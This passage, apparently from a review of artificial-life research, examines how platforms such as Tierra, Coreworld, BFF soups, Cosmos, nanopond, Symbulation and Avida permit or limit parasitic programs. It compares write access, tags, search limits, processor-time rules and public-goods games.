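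The researchers tried some of their own programs in this world and some that players had written for Core War, and all of them died out. An eight-instruction replicator filled part of the memory with copies, but these soon broke down into loops that copied one instruction over and over, overwriting more and more of the memory.

Some runs ended with a mixture of two instructions, SPL and MOV. MOV copies the contents of one cell to another. The MOVs copied both kinds of instruction, and the SPLs supplied both with pointers. The mixture spread through the memory and survived damage that would have stopped an ordinary program, because its instructions did not have to be in a particular order.

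It is hard to say whether anything in Coreworld was a parasite. SPL and MOV each provide something the other lacks, so their relationship is closer to mutualism. In another run, 2,859 of the 3,584 cells ended up containing CMP, an instruction that compares two values and copies nothing. Rasmussen and colleagues attributed such build-ups to copying loops. One could call CMP a free-rider on these loops, although it's a stretch to call a single instruction a program. The group also found that activity usually collapsed when MOV had almost disappeared, because little else could copy anything.

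Adami later blamed the failure of these experiments on overwriting. He said that the programs inevitably overwrote their neighbours while copying themselves, so populations died very quickly, and that Tierra removed the problem. Rasmussen and colleagues gave more weight to the brittleness of the programs. Changing any one instruction in their replicator, or sending a stray pointer into it, stopped it from replicating. They also recognised that contact was a problem, because two organisms in a one-dimensional memory could not pass without altering each other.

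These explanations are compatible, since a brittle program cannot survive being overwritten, but they suggest different remedies. If Adami is right, write protection might have been enough, but if brittleness was the main problem, the programs also needed a more forgiving language. Ray introduced write protection and changed the language at the same time, so Tierra's success does not show whether write protection alone would have been enough.

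### Why open writing can mean fewer parasites

If stray writes struck Tierra's soup at random, they would interrupt the parasite's replication less often than the ancestor's, so overwriting does not necessarily harm parasites more than hosts. The ancestor needs its 80 instructions to stay intact for the 813 steps of a normal replication. The parasite also needs 80 intact instructions, its own 45 and the 35 in the host's copying routine, but only for about 463 steps.

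On this rough argument, a little overwriting might help parasites. With more overwriting, the hosts would fail to replace themselves, and the parasites would die out with them. A researcher could test this by switching off Tierra's write protection and leaving the other rules unchanged.

A parasite in Tierra needs a free block of memory for its offspring. Write access would also let a program put its offspring on top of a neighbour, but a parasite that did this to its host would erase the code it depends on. A program with its own copying routine does not have this problem, and the simplest way for it to use a neighbour is as space for its offspring.

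### Replicators from random code

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago built a system in which programs reproduce by overwriting each other. They started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Unlike Ray, they did not supply an ancestor. The software repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them into a 128-byte tape and ran it for a limited number of steps. It then cut the tape in half and returned both halves to the soup.

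The main language was BFF, which extends a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck. BFF has an instruction pointer and two heads that mark positions on the tape. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions for moving the heads, changing a byte, copying a byte from one head to the other, or looping. The rest do nothing when executed.

While two programs are joined, either one can read, write and execute anything on the tape. Programs cannot access each other at other times. Access is not quite symmetrical, because execution starts at the first byte of the left-hand program, which may erase its partner before the partner executes any instructions.

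Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran this soup 1,000 times with the same settings. They detected takeovers by replicators from a jump in a measure of complexity, which they estimated by compressing the soup's contents. Replicators took over in 40 per cent of runs within about 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing. When the researchers turned mutation off and fixed the sequence of pairings, replicators took over in about half the runs. With a variant of another language, Forth, replicators took over in almost all runs within 1,000 epochs.

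Even with open access, no replicators appeared in soups using SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, after billions of executions. When the researchers added a hand-written replicator, it spread readily, so replication was possible and advantageous in SUBLEQ, but random changes did not produce one. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. None arose spontaneously in a variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator either.

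"Computational Life" describes no replicator that is clearly a parasite. The paper represents replication as a reaction in which a replicator and its "food" produce two replicators. The food is another program, but the replicator uses only the space that program occupies, not its code. In a soup of programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, some replicators formed what the researchers considered a sort of symbiotic ecosystem, but the researchers did not work out which replicators depended on which.

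One Forth replicator did use its neighbour's contents. It arose in a version with a single long tape instead of separate programs, and its loop copied the beginning of the next replicator on the tape instead of its own. The next replicator was normally a copy of the same one, so these replicators resembled Tierra's social programs more than parasites.

### A copying loop on the wrong side

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues print the full code of one BFF replicator, and it suggests that other programs can benefit from the replicator. Both heads start at the first byte of the joined tape. On each pass of the loop, the write head moves one place left, wrapping around to the end of the tape on the first pass. The loop then copies the byte at the read head to the write head's position, and the read head moves one place right. This writes a backward copy of the left-hand program into the right-hand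 half. The replicator reads the same in both directions, so its backward copy works too.

This loop copies whichever program is on the left, whether or not it is the replicator, just as Tierra's copying routine copies whichever program the registers point to. If a string of random bytes is on the left and the replicator is on the right, the instruction pointer will usually pass through the random bytes with little effect and enter the replicator's loop. The loop then copies the random bytes backward over the replicator until it overwrites part of itself and stops. The soup now contains two versions of the random string and no replicator.

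This is an inference from the published code, but one of the reported results fits it closely. When the replicator is on the right, a closing bracket (the instruction that ends a loop) in the left-hand program would protect it, because the pointer would jump back or the run would end before reaching the replicator. About 22 per cent of random 64-byte programs contain a closing bracket. A lone replicator should therefore double when it is on the left, which happens half the time, and disappear in about 78 per cent of interactions when it is on the right.

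If a population starts at one and at each step grows by one with probability *b* or shrinks by one with probability *d*, its chance of escaping extinction is 1 − *d*/*b*. Here *b* is 0.5 and *d* is about 0.39, which gives a chance of about 22 per cent. When the researchers placed a copy of this replicator in fresh soups, it led to a takeover within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs. They attributed the failures to mutation and to left-hand programs destroying the replicator. According to this calculation, the replicator's own loop causes most of the failures. The calculation leaves out mutation and some rarer complications, so the match may be partly luck.

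In these encounters, the random string counts as a parasite on the replicator's code, but it loses its host in the process. To be copied again, it must meet another replicator and again be on the left. If it is on the right, the replicator overwrites it. The 45-instruction parasite in Tierra can use the same host repeatedly, and so can its offspring.

A joined-tape soup also removes the advantage that Tierra's parasite got from being short. Every BFF program has 64 bytes, and the software pairs programs without regard to their contents. A program that lost its copying loop would still have 64 bytes to copy and would get no more interactions.

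### What the follow-up experiments changed

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Two of them helped test this more directly in a later paper, in which Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect individual replicators in *BFF* instead of waiting for one to take over the soup. In the joined-tape soup, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so this amounts to testing 5 million programs.

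Drawing programs at random was slower, taking about 29 million programs. But when the researchers adjusted the odds so that half of the random bytes were instructions, it took only 450,000. They concluded that interaction is not an unusually good way to find replicators. This seems right, although the comparison depends on which bytes the random search favours. When they mutated existing programs at rates similar to those in the soup, with all byte values equally likely, the search took at least 200 million.

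Programs must still interact for replicators to spread. If each program mutates separately, a replicator has nowhere to put its copy. So in this system, write access to a partner matters mainly for reproduction, and random mutation can produce the first replicator.

The new detector would probably miss parasites. It joins a candidate program to the left of random bytes and runs them together, then repeats this with the result, five times in all. It counts the candidate as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved. A program that needed a particular host's code would fail this test because the detector never supplies a host. The earlier compression method cannot distinguish a soup full of replicators from one full of programs that other programs copy. The lack of reported parasites is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

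In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested 32-byte Z80 programs on mathematical problems as well as letting them replicate. A program that solved its problem was certain to get an interaction in that round, while one that failed had a 30 per cent chance. Solving the problem did not copy the program, and programs that could copy themselves eventually overwrote those that could not.

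The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, the number of problems solved fell, because they had no room for solutions and overwrote programs that had them. Replicators built around LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them. The new replicators needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of problems solved then rose.

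A parasite might benefit in this soup, since any bytes it saved on copying could go towards solving problems, but with the block-copy instruction LDIR available it would save only a few. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such systems with the self-reproducing cellular automata of John von Neumann and Christopher Langton, in which the replicator must contain the machinery that builds its copy. When the virtual machine does more of this work, a parasite saves less by leaving it to a host.

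### Core War evolved by language models

The most recent work on Core War shows what open write access favours when programs compete to survive. Kumar and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify warriors. In each round of a run, they selected for warriors that did well against the winners of earlier rounds. They made 96 runs from different starting warriors. To keep some variety, the software retained the best warrior of each type, classified by how many processes it created and how much memory it used.

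Warriors that created many processes tended to do best, because an opponent has to stop every process, so a single overwritten instruction is rarely fatal. Among warriors with few processes, those that used more memory did better. One evolved warrior combined bombing with self-replication, and another defeated about 80 per cent of a collection of human-written warriors. Coreworld's most durable product, the mixture of SPL and MOV, also relied on producing many pointers.

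Over successive rounds, warriors from different runs became more alike in how they performed against human-written opponents, but not in their code. Kumar and colleagues took this as a sign of pressure towards one general-purpose way of fighting. The trend was weak, and they could detect it only by combining many runs.

They do not report any parasites, but their scoring gave parasites little chance. The warriors still alive at each time step share a fixed number of points, so in a battle between two, a warrior that keeps its host alive earns half as much per step as it would after eliminating it. A warrior's copies of itself count only if they help it survive the battle, because the software selects which code goes on to the next round. If warriors earned points for copies instead, an opponent with a working copying routine might be worth keeping alive.

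## Messages, matching rules and distance limits as partial barriers

Some platforms fall between Tierra, where a program can run any code it reaches, and basic Avida, where a program can run only its own code. They allow contact between programs but make it conditional on a message, a matching pattern or a maximum distance. How well these restrictions work against parasites depends on which programs can meet them and how easily.

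### Contact by message in Cosmos

In the unpublished manuscript *The COSMOS Environment and REPLiCa Programming Language* (1996), Tim Taylor described the design of Cosmos before he had built it. In this design, a cell can read, write and execute only inside its own boundary. Each cell is a single process, and most organisms that evolved in Cosmos had only one cell. To affect another organism, a cell composes a string in its own memory and broadcasts it. The string enters another cell only if that cell executes a receive instruction.

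*From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, Taylor's doctoral thesis (1999), gives the final rules. Cells live on a grid, and every message has one of 16 type numbers. The receiving cell chooses a type and one of eight directions, and the system searches a set number of squares in that direction. Messages fade and eventually disappear.

A received message is normally data, but if its type number matches that of the receiver's genome, the receiver may execute it as though it were part of the genome. Taylor recognised that this allowed parasitism and listed some defences. A cell could delete the message, stop receiving messages of that type, or acquire a different genome type by mutation. He also noted that an organism could broadcast a kill instruction and collect the energy released when a receiver executed it.

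No parasites appeared in the first three runs. Taylor and Hallam had expected this because cells could not directly execute one another's code. Their evidence was that all self-replicating genomes alive at any one time were roughly the same length, whereas Tierra's parasites are much shorter than their hosts. Comparing lengths would not reveal an exploiter of ordinary length, such as Tierra's hyper-parasite, which was as long as the ancestor.

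Taylor later tried an ancestor that depended on messages. It reproduced sexually, in that "females" copied their genomes into messages and broadcast them, while "males" received the messages and copied them into offspring. A male therefore spent its own processor time reproducing another organism's genome, which a parasite could exploit. In all nine runs, asexual organisms replaced the sexual ones within 90,000 time slices, while the runs typically lasted about a million. A minor mutation in the code for collecting messages was enough to turn a male into an independent self-copier. Parasites had little time to exploit the males' copying before it disappeared.

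### Importing a neighbour's code

Taylor also added a setting that imitates Tierra's open code. Execution in Cosmos starts where a short pattern, called a promoter, matches part of the genome. With the setting on, the system responds to each new promoter by copying the genomes of adjacent cells, one at a time, into the cell's store of received messages and checking each for a match. If a copy matches, the cell executes it. The system checks the cell's own genome only after trying those of its neighbors.

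Taylor ran this version nine times and found no parasites. He thought the mechanism was too complicated for evolution to exploit, and noted that no single mutation would turn the ancestor into a working parasite, whereas in Tierra one mutation is enough. His explanation is plausible, but the runs were a poor test of it. Tierra's programs normally use their own routines because those are nearest, whereas this setting made healthy programs run their neighbours' code first. Organisms identical to the ancestor averaged 0.277 faulty offspring each, compared with 0.010 in the standard runs. Adaptive change soon practically stopped in eight of the nine populations, and the ninth had shrunk to a single program by time slice 87,600.

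A short parasite might not have had any advantage in these runs anyway. Under Cosmos's standard settings, longer programs execute more instructions per time slice, so a program that dropped its copying routine would lose processor time. Tierra's first parasite would have lost time under a similar rule.

Cosmos did, however, allow one form of exploitation that needed no messages, known as energy parasitism. A cell uses one energy token for each instruction it runs, and it must collect these tokens from the grid. Every organism needs an instruction to collect tokens, but under the standard rules that instruction can also take them from neighbours. If a cell's square has too few tokens, the system makes up the shortfall from other cells on that square or the eight around it. The rules that protected a cell's code therefore did not protect its processor time. In many runs, organisms grew longer,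 collected more and drained their neighbours until the neighbours died. Taylor could prevent this with a setting that restricted each cell to the tokens on its own square.

### Labels, guesses and tags

A type number in Cosmos is a weak form of identification. All the descendants of one ancestor start with the same genome type, so a sender's type will match its neighbours' until one of them mutates. The receiver has more control, because it gets no messages unless it executes the receive instruction. But it selects messages by type, and any organism can use any type. The grid broadcasts messages of type 15, which report the number of cells and free tokens on each square. Taylor did not reserve this number, so an organism could broadcast a false report with the same type.

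Adam Ierymenko's *nanopond.c*, a digital evolution platform written as a single source file, uses a matching test when one cell tries to access a neighbour. Each cell in its 800-by-600 grid holds a genome of up to 1,024 four-bit values. The first value, called the logo, is a label that the cell never executes, and the rest are instructions. A program reproduces by copying itself into an output buffer, which the system then tries to write over an adjacent cell. The program can also try to kill a neighbour or share energy with one. On each attempt, the system compares the number in the program's only register, called its guess, with the neighbour's logo.

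The documentation presents this as a password, with access granted if the guess matches the logo. Cells that have no energy, or that the system has filled with random bits, are open to everyone. The code is more complicated because the test has been probabilistic since version 1.5. The system counts the number of bits, *d*, in which the guess and the logo differ, and draws a random number from 0 to 15. According to a comment in the code, one version of the test applies to harmful interactions and another to helpful ones. Their chances of success are:

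harmful access: (*d* + 1)/16

helpful access: (16 − *d*)/16

An attacker with a perfect guess succeeds only 6 per cent of the time, while one that gets all four bits wrong succeeds 31 per cent of the time. For helpful access, the chance falls from 100 per cent with a perfect guess to 75 per cent with the worst one. The same comment describes the opposite relationship in both cases, so either the comment or the code is presumably wrong. As the code stands, a program that uses its own logo as its guess will rarely succeed in harming close relatives.

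Both sides can evolve, since the visitor controls the guess and the resident's lineage controls the logo. There are only 16 possible values, so mutation should soon find the guess that works best against a common logo. That would raise an attacker's success rate from 19 per cent, the average for random guesses, to 31 per cent. A resident lineage could then reduce the rate to as little as 6 per cent by changing its logo, and this would not disrupt its program because the logo is never executed. Harmful access is never certain or impossible, so repeated attempts could get past even the best logo, although an attacker loses energy whenever it fails to kill a viable neighbour. Ierymenko compares the resulting evolution to Core War. His documentation describes no runs with the test removed, so it is hard to say how much exploitation the test prevents.

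Longer labels would be harder to guess, but they would not keep out a parasite that inherited the right label from its host's lineage, as Tierra's first parasite inherited its markers. Avida requires a parasite to perform a computing task that its host also performs, so the parasite at least needs working code rather than a copied label.

Labels may be more useful when parasites and hosts are separate populations, as they are in *Symbulation*, a platform for studying symbiosis in which hosts coevolve with symbionts that live inside them. In its default mode, a genome is a single number from −1 to 1, where negative values mean defence or theft and positive values mean donation. Each host receives 25 resources per step. If the host's value is −0.3 and its symbiont's is −0.8, the host spends 7.5 resources on defence, and the symbiont steals half of the remaining 17.5. The host needs 100 resources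 to reproduce, which takes 12 steps at this rate, compared with 4 for an uninfected host that keeps everything.

Hosts cannot refuse entry to symbionts under the default rules. When a symbiont has accumulated 50 resources, it sends an offspring to a random host, and the offspring dies only if that host is already infected. Hosts cannot remove a symbiont after it enters, so they would have to stop parasites from entering. In experiments using this mode, tags for choosing partners enabled hosts to exclude parasites.

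A rough calculation suggests how imperfect tags could do this. If half the hosts are uninfected, a symbiont needs an average of two attempts and 100 resources for each new infection. If tags also blocked three out of four of its offspring, it would need an average of eight attempts and 400 resources. It might not live long enough to collect them, especially if its theft slowed its host's reproduction.

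When entry depends on matching tags, hosts are protected only while their tags differ enough from the parasites' tags. Selection favours hosts whose tags move away from those of the parasites, and parasites whose tags follow. A host that changes its tag may also shut out symbionts that would have helped it.

### Tierra's search limit

Tierra does not check labels of this kind, but a program can jump to another's code only if that code lies within the search limit, which Ray usually set to between 200 and 400 instructions. A limit short enough to keep parasites out could also hinder the ancestor, which has to search for its own markers under the same limit.

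In Ray's listing, the ancestor measures itself by searching from instruction 16 for its end marker, which is 59 places away at instruction 75. The 45-instruction parasite calls the copying routine from its instruction 28. If an ancestor lies immediately after the parasite in memory, the routine's marker begins 57 places from the call. Any search limit long enough for the ancestor to measure itself therefore also lets the parasite use the copying routine of an ancestor in that position.

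The 80-instruction mutant that produces the parasite must search farther, because in a soup of intact ancestors the nearest copying routine it can use is in the program before it, at least 65 places from its call. With a limit of 60, the ancestor could still reproduce but this mutant could not, so the parasite would not arise by the route Ray described, though a parasite inserted by hand could reproduce. These distances come from the listing, not from runs at that setting. The protection would probably not last, because as organisms evolved to be shorter, their markers would lie closer together. The limit would also prevent organisms from becoming much longer than the ancestor, unless they evolved another way to measure themselves.

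At Ray's usual limits, a parasite can reach several programs. An ancestor and its unfinished offspring take up 160 instructions, so a search of 200 places in each direction covers about two and a half adults, and a search of 400 covers five. Suppose there are four neighbours in reach and each is a host with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of them is a host is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

A parasite's chance of having a usable copying routine within reach is 34 per cent when hosts make up a tenth of the population and 94 per cent when they make up half. The calculation assumes that programs are placed at random, that any host in reach has a usable copying routine, and that dead or unfinished programs contain no usable code.

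The same formula gives a rough estimate of how scarce hosts must become before parasites stop gaining on them. On the earlier estimate, a parasite that always finds a copying routine replicates about 1.76 times as fast as the ancestor. If it produces nothing when it finds none, and both kinds of program die at the same rate, then with *n* neighbours in reach the two reproduce equally fast when

1.76 × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] = 1.

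| Neighbours in reach | Chance of finding a host when hosts are 10% | Chance when hosts are 50% | Share of hosts at which parasites stop gaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 75% | 34% |
| 4 | 34% | 94% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.9% | 8% |

A rare parasite can spread even with one neighbour in reach, because nearly all of its possible neighbours are hosts. A shorter search limit would leave more hosts alive when the parasites stopped gaining, but it would not exclude parasites altogether. The true break-even shares are probably somewhat higher than these, because failed calls also move a parasite up the reaper's queue.

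### When neighbours are relatives

Random placement is a reasonable assumption for a well-mixed population. If offspring stay near their parents, however, parasites will tend to be surrounded by other parasites. Suppose hosts make up half of the population but only a fifth of the programs around a typical parasite. If the parasite can reach only four neighbours, its chance of finding a host is 59 per cent, compared with 94 per cent under random placement.

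Cosmos provides some evidence that distance can limit the damage from energy theft. In most runs the organisms lost the ability to move, and those that survived after their neighbours were drained could settle into a stable arrangement. Taylor also tried delivering energy to random squares, which made the ability to move useful. In two of these runs, organisms that drained their neighbours could still move, so the population could not settle into a stable arrangement. Both populations fell below 150, smaller than usual when organisms drain their neighbours, even though Taylor supplied three times the standard amount of energy.

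Keeping offspring close to their parents can also affect cooperation. Researchers using *Symbulation* varied the rate of vertical transmission, the chance that a symbiont passes to its host's offspring when the host reproduces. As expected, higher rates led to more mutualism, because a symbiont that spreads this way benefits when its host reproduces. The researchers also compared worlds where offspring were born next to their parents with worlds where they were placed at random. Local birth increased mutualism when vertical transmission was low or high but reduced it at intermediate rates, contrary to the researchers' predictions.

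One possible reason is that local birth has opposing effects. A symbiont that weakens nearby hosts harms those its own offspring will need, which favours less harmful symbionts. But a symbiont that helps its host reproduce may gain little, because the new host can land on and kill a neighbour that may well carry one of the symbiont's relatives. The balance between these effects could change with the rate of vertical transmission, but this does not explain why local birth reduced mutualism only in the middle of the range.

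## Competition for processor time, space and shared resources

Even if a platform stops programs from reading, running or overwriting each other's code, the programs still share processor time, space and sometimes a supply of resources. One program can therefore gain at another's expense through the rules that divide these up.

Much of this is plain competition. In Avida, a newborn usually takes the cell of an existing organism, which dies, but the newborn uses none of its victim's code or processor time. Free-riding requires a good that several programs share but only some contribute to. Symbulation (2021) announced a mode of the Symbulation platform in which symbionts in the same host can contribute to a common pool. A symbiont that contributes nothing can still benefit from the others' contributions.

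A program can also take resources that another has gathered. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* describes an early case in EVOLVE III, whose organisms collected resources to survive and reproduce. In 1992, O'Callaghan and Conrad let these organisms gather resources from each other, and the main relationship they observed was parasitic. The population grew, which the review attributes to the new niche. Similar permission had a different effect in Cosmos, where populations tended to shrink when organisms drained their neighbours' energy.

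### Processor time by head or by size

Ray made the length of an organism's time slice in Tierra adjustable. For an organism of *n* instructions, it is proportional to

*n*ˢ,

where *s* is a setting called the slicer power. At power 0, every organism gets the same slice. At power 1, an organism twice as long gets a slice twice as long, so processor time is shared out according to the memory that organisms occupy.

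Suppose the 80-instruction ancestor gets 80 steps per turn. At power 0, the 45-instruction parasite also gets 80 steps. That gives it 1.78 steps for each instruction in its genome, compared with one for the ancestor. At power 1, the parasite gets 45 steps, so both programs have one step per instruction. The table adds other powers. Its last column uses the earlier estimates of 463 steps for the parasite to replicate and 813 for the ancestor, and assumes the parasite always finds a copying routine.

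| Slicer power | Parasite's steps per turn | Parasite's steps per instruction | Ancestor's steps per instruction | Parasite's rate of reproduction (ancestor = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1.78 | 1 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 45 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 34 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 |

The two programs reproduce equally fast at a power of about 0.98. On these figures, changing a single setting would remove the parasite's advantage, even though the parasite could still read and run its neighbours' code.

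Intermediate settings would protect some hosts. With four neighbours within reach and programs placed at random, parasites at power 0 stop gaining when hosts fall to about 19 per cent of the population, while at power 0.5 they would stop at about 30 per cent.

The slicer power also affects hyper-parasites. The slice depends on the size of the organism that owns the processor, so at power 1 a processor captured from the 45-instruction parasite still gets 45 steps per turn. An 80-instruction hyper-parasite with one captured processor would produce offspring about 1.56 times as fast as it would alone, compared with about twice as fast at power 0.

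Ray's competition trials between self-sufficient organisms suggest how large an advantage a program needs to win. An organism of 79 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle with one of 80, and also with one of 81. Against one of 82, the cycle became chaotic after about 4 million instructions had been executed, but neither organism had an advantage. The 79-instruction organism quickly beat the inefficient organism of 89, but otherwise had a clear advantage only when its competitor had 90 instructions. By the ancestor's copying formula, it would replicate about 14 per cent faster than that competitor.

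The parasite's 76 per cent advantage at power 0 is far above this range, although the comparison is rough because the parasite needs hosts. At power 0.9 its advantage would be only about 5 per cent, which might not be enough for it to spread.

### Runs without a size advantage

Ray ran Tierra at power 1 in his longest runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions. Organisms with lengths in the 80s dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Organisms about 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. None of these communities had returned to small sizes by the time he wrote.

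When the slicing rule instead favoured small programs, small parasites proliferated. Genomes usually grew gradually when it favoured large programs, levelling off in the upper hundreds of instructions, although in one run they passed 23,000.

Under the copying formula, long programs have a slight advantage even at power 1, because they spread the fixed steps of replication over more instructions. The ancestor needs 10.16 steps per instruction copied, and a 400-instruction program using the same method would need 10.03. This 1.3 per cent difference seems too small to explain such an abrupt change. A better algorithm is a more plausible cause. Ray had raised the search limit to 10,000 so that large organisms could evolve if their size gave them some algorithmic advantage.

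Large organisms also use more of the common memory. Making room for a 400-instruction offspring can require the deaths of five ancestor-sized organisms, and these are whichever organisms are next in line to die, rather than the parent. At power 1, the rules therefore favor large organisms, which get longer slices while the whole population shares the loss of the space they occupy.

Large genomes were, however, more prone to copying errors. Two communities died out shortly after their dominant genome lengths rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the genomes grew. At his usual copying-error rates, a 1,400-instruction genome would have between 0.56 and 1.4 errors per copy, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for the ancestor. He suggested that the genomes had "melted" because hardly any could copy themselves accurately.

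These runs are weak evidence that a size-neutral rule keeps parasites out. Ray studied the ecology in detail only in communities where small size was an advantage, so parasites may have gone unreported elsewhere. By the formula, the 45-instruction parasite would be only 1 per cent slower than the ancestor, and his competition trials suggest that it could survive that disadvantage. The higher search limit would also have made hosts easier to find. A cleaner test would keep the search limit fixed, vary only the slicer power and count the parasites.

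### The reaper queue

The time-slicing rule affects how fast a parasite can reproduce, and the reaper queue affects how long it has to do so. Without errors, organisms would die in order of birth. Each time an organism executes an instruction that fails, it moves up one place towards removal, unless the organism ahead has accumulated more errors. An organism can move down a place by successfully executing either of two instructions that are difficult to execute without an error.

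A scarcity of hosts limits parasites, because a parasite's call counts as an error if it finds no copying routine within reach. As the parasites die off, the hosts recover, and the parasites can then increase again. Ray found that the two populations cycle in the way the Lotka–Volterra equations describe for predators and prey.

By a rough estimate, errors alone would shorten the life of a parasite that never found a host by about a tenth. In a normal replication, everything outside the copying loop takes 19 steps. If a parasite goes round its main loop again when its call fails, it will make an error about every 20 steps. Organisms in a newly filled soup usually reproduce only once before they die, so the estimate assumes a typical life of about 840 steps. In that time, the parasite would make about 42 errors and climb at most 42 places in a queue of about 375.

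On this estimate, a parasite without a host dies out mainly because it leaves no offspring, and the queue only speeds this up. Errors shorten the parasite's life more when births are rare, because the queue then moves slowly. At a quarter of the earlier birth rate, the same errors would shorten its life by nearly a third. Births are likely to be rarer when hosts are scarce, so the reaper is probably most effective at removing parasites then.

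However, the reaper penalises failed instructions whatever their cause, so it does not specifically target parasites. A parasite that always has a host nearby may make no more errors than the host does, and a self-sufficient organism with faulty code can rise in the queue just as a starving parasite does.

Parasites that the reaper keeps in check may even help some hosts. Ray started a community with 20 size classes of hosts, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest were left. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 15 host size classes survived, along with the parasite.

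He compared the parasite to a keystone species, which prevents a few competitors from crowding out the rest. Perhaps repeated falls in host numbers gave slower hosts more room, but he did not establish the mechanism, and he reported only one comparison.

### Space and resources in Avida

Avida's standard setup has no comparable queue. Ofria and Wilke write that the system places each offspring at random, typically replacing another member of the population. An organism's age and errors therefore do not affect its chance of dying, and a program that has stopped reproducing is as likely to survive as a healthy one. In a population of *N*, a given organism survives *N* births with probability (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ, or about 37 per cent when *N* is large. If some other rule let a parasite use a host, random replacement would give it more time to wait for one than Tierra's queue does.

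Where offspring are placed can also affect which symbionts are available. In Symbulation, placing offspring next to their parents unexpectedly reduced mutualism at intermediate rates of vertical transmission. In an abstract reproduced in Symbulation's *Program Listing for File*, the researchers explain this with evidence that clusters of closely related organisms, which they call quasi-species, can purge parasites and so reduce the diversity of available symbionts. A placement rule that helps hosts get rid of parasites may thus also leave them with fewer potential mutualists.

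Avida divides processor time partly according to what organisms compute. Ofria and Wilke trace this to Adami's work with Tierra in 1992. He wanted programs to evolve the ability to add numbers, so he monitored their inputs and outputs and gave extra processor cycles to any program whose output was the sum of two inputs. If the bonus exceeded the cycles a program had used for the calculation, it had more left for replication.

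A reward for performing tasks such as addition could also favour parasitism in a shared memory. A program in Tierra might run a neighbour's addition routine on its own inputs and collect the reward without carrying the routine in its genome. Avida's separate memories prevent this, so each organism needs its own code for the task.

Programs can still compete for the rewards. Avida's environments can include resources that run out, that are confined to one area, or that organisms convert into other resources. Suppose a resource provides 1,000 bonus cycles per round, divided equally among the programs that perform some task, and the task takes each of them 20 cycles. Each program then gains a net 80 cycles if ten perform the task, 20 if 25 do, and none if 50 do. Every additional program reduces the others' share, but none is free-riding, since all of them do the work.

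Resource conversion lets one program live on what another produces. If the producer has no use for the product, it loses nothing and the relationship is commensal. The relationship would be closer to parasitism if the producer needed the product and the other program consumed it first. A single resource rule can therefore permit both relationships.

### Symbionts sharing a host

Economists and biologists study free-riding with a simple model, the public goods game. Each player may put tokens into a pool, the pool grows by a multiplier *r*, and all the players share it equally whether or not they contributed. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) gives the condition for a dilemma. In a group made up of one player and *k* others, it arises when

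1 < *r* < *k* + 1.

If *r* is greater than 1, everyone does better when all contribute than when nobody does. But a player gets back only *r*/(*k* + 1) tokens for each token it contributes, which is a loss if *r* is below *k* + 1. A player then does even better by keeping its tokens and sharing what the others contribute.

In a mathematical version of the game, the population moves towards a single outcome. In the paper's simulations, each player inherited only a probability of contributing. The results agreed with the theory, except that mutation blurred the transition between cooperation and free-riding.

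In Symbulation's version, the players are symbionts in the same host. Symbulation's *Program Listing for File ConfigSetup.h* sets the multiplier at 1.1 by default. A symbiont that has the host to itself and contributes 10 resources should get 11 back. Two symbionts that share the pool equally would also get 11 each if both contributed 10. If only one contributes, each gets 5.5, so the contributor loses 4.5 and the free-rider gains 5.5. With five symbionts and one contributor, each gets 2.2.

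A larger multiplier would make contributing worthwhile in larger groups. At a multiplier of 5, a symbiont would gain from its own contribution in groups of up to four, break even in a group of five and lose in a group of six. Free-riding therefore depends on both the multiplier and the number of symbionts that the host admits.

The default settings also switch the game off and set the symbionts' starting donation rate to zero. A researcher who switched the game on without changing that rate would be testing whether contributors can evolve among free-riders. To test whether free-riders can invade a cooperative population, the researcher would have to start the symbionts at a higher rate.

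Symbulation normally limits each host to one symbiont. When researchers allowed several to infect the same host in the public-goods mode, mutualism became less stable. The calculation above suggests one reason, but it covers only contributions to the pool. Mutualism also depends on what symbionts do for the host. If one symbiont helps the host obtain more resources, its neighbours may similarly share the benefit without helping.

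Steidinger and Bever modelled this problem in plants. A plant can reward useful symbionts over exploiters by directing resources to the structures that provide a service, such as the root nodules of legumes. But several symbionts often colonise the same structure. Discriminating between structures doesn't help the plant discriminate between the symbionts inside one, so an exploiter can share the rewards that a mutualist beside it has generated.

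A digital platform could avoid free-riding among symbionts by recording each one's contribution and rewarding it accordingly. Symbulation usually allows only one symbiont per host, which is simpler because there is no other symbiont to free-ride. But in the default mode, that one symbiont can still steal the host's resources.

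## Whether a design can exclude parasites, and what exclusion costs

Matching rules, distance limits and time-sharing rules can make parasitism harder or less profitable. Of the designs covered so far, only basic Avida's separate memories completely stop programs from using each other's code. The biologists Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) argue in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* that evolving replicators will always produce parasites and can never get rid of them for good. A replicator here is anything that multiplies by copying, whether a molecule or a program.

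### Two signals in one genome

Koonin and colleagues start with a replicator that encodes a replicase, the machinery that does the copying, and carries a recognition signal that the replicase uses to find something to copy.

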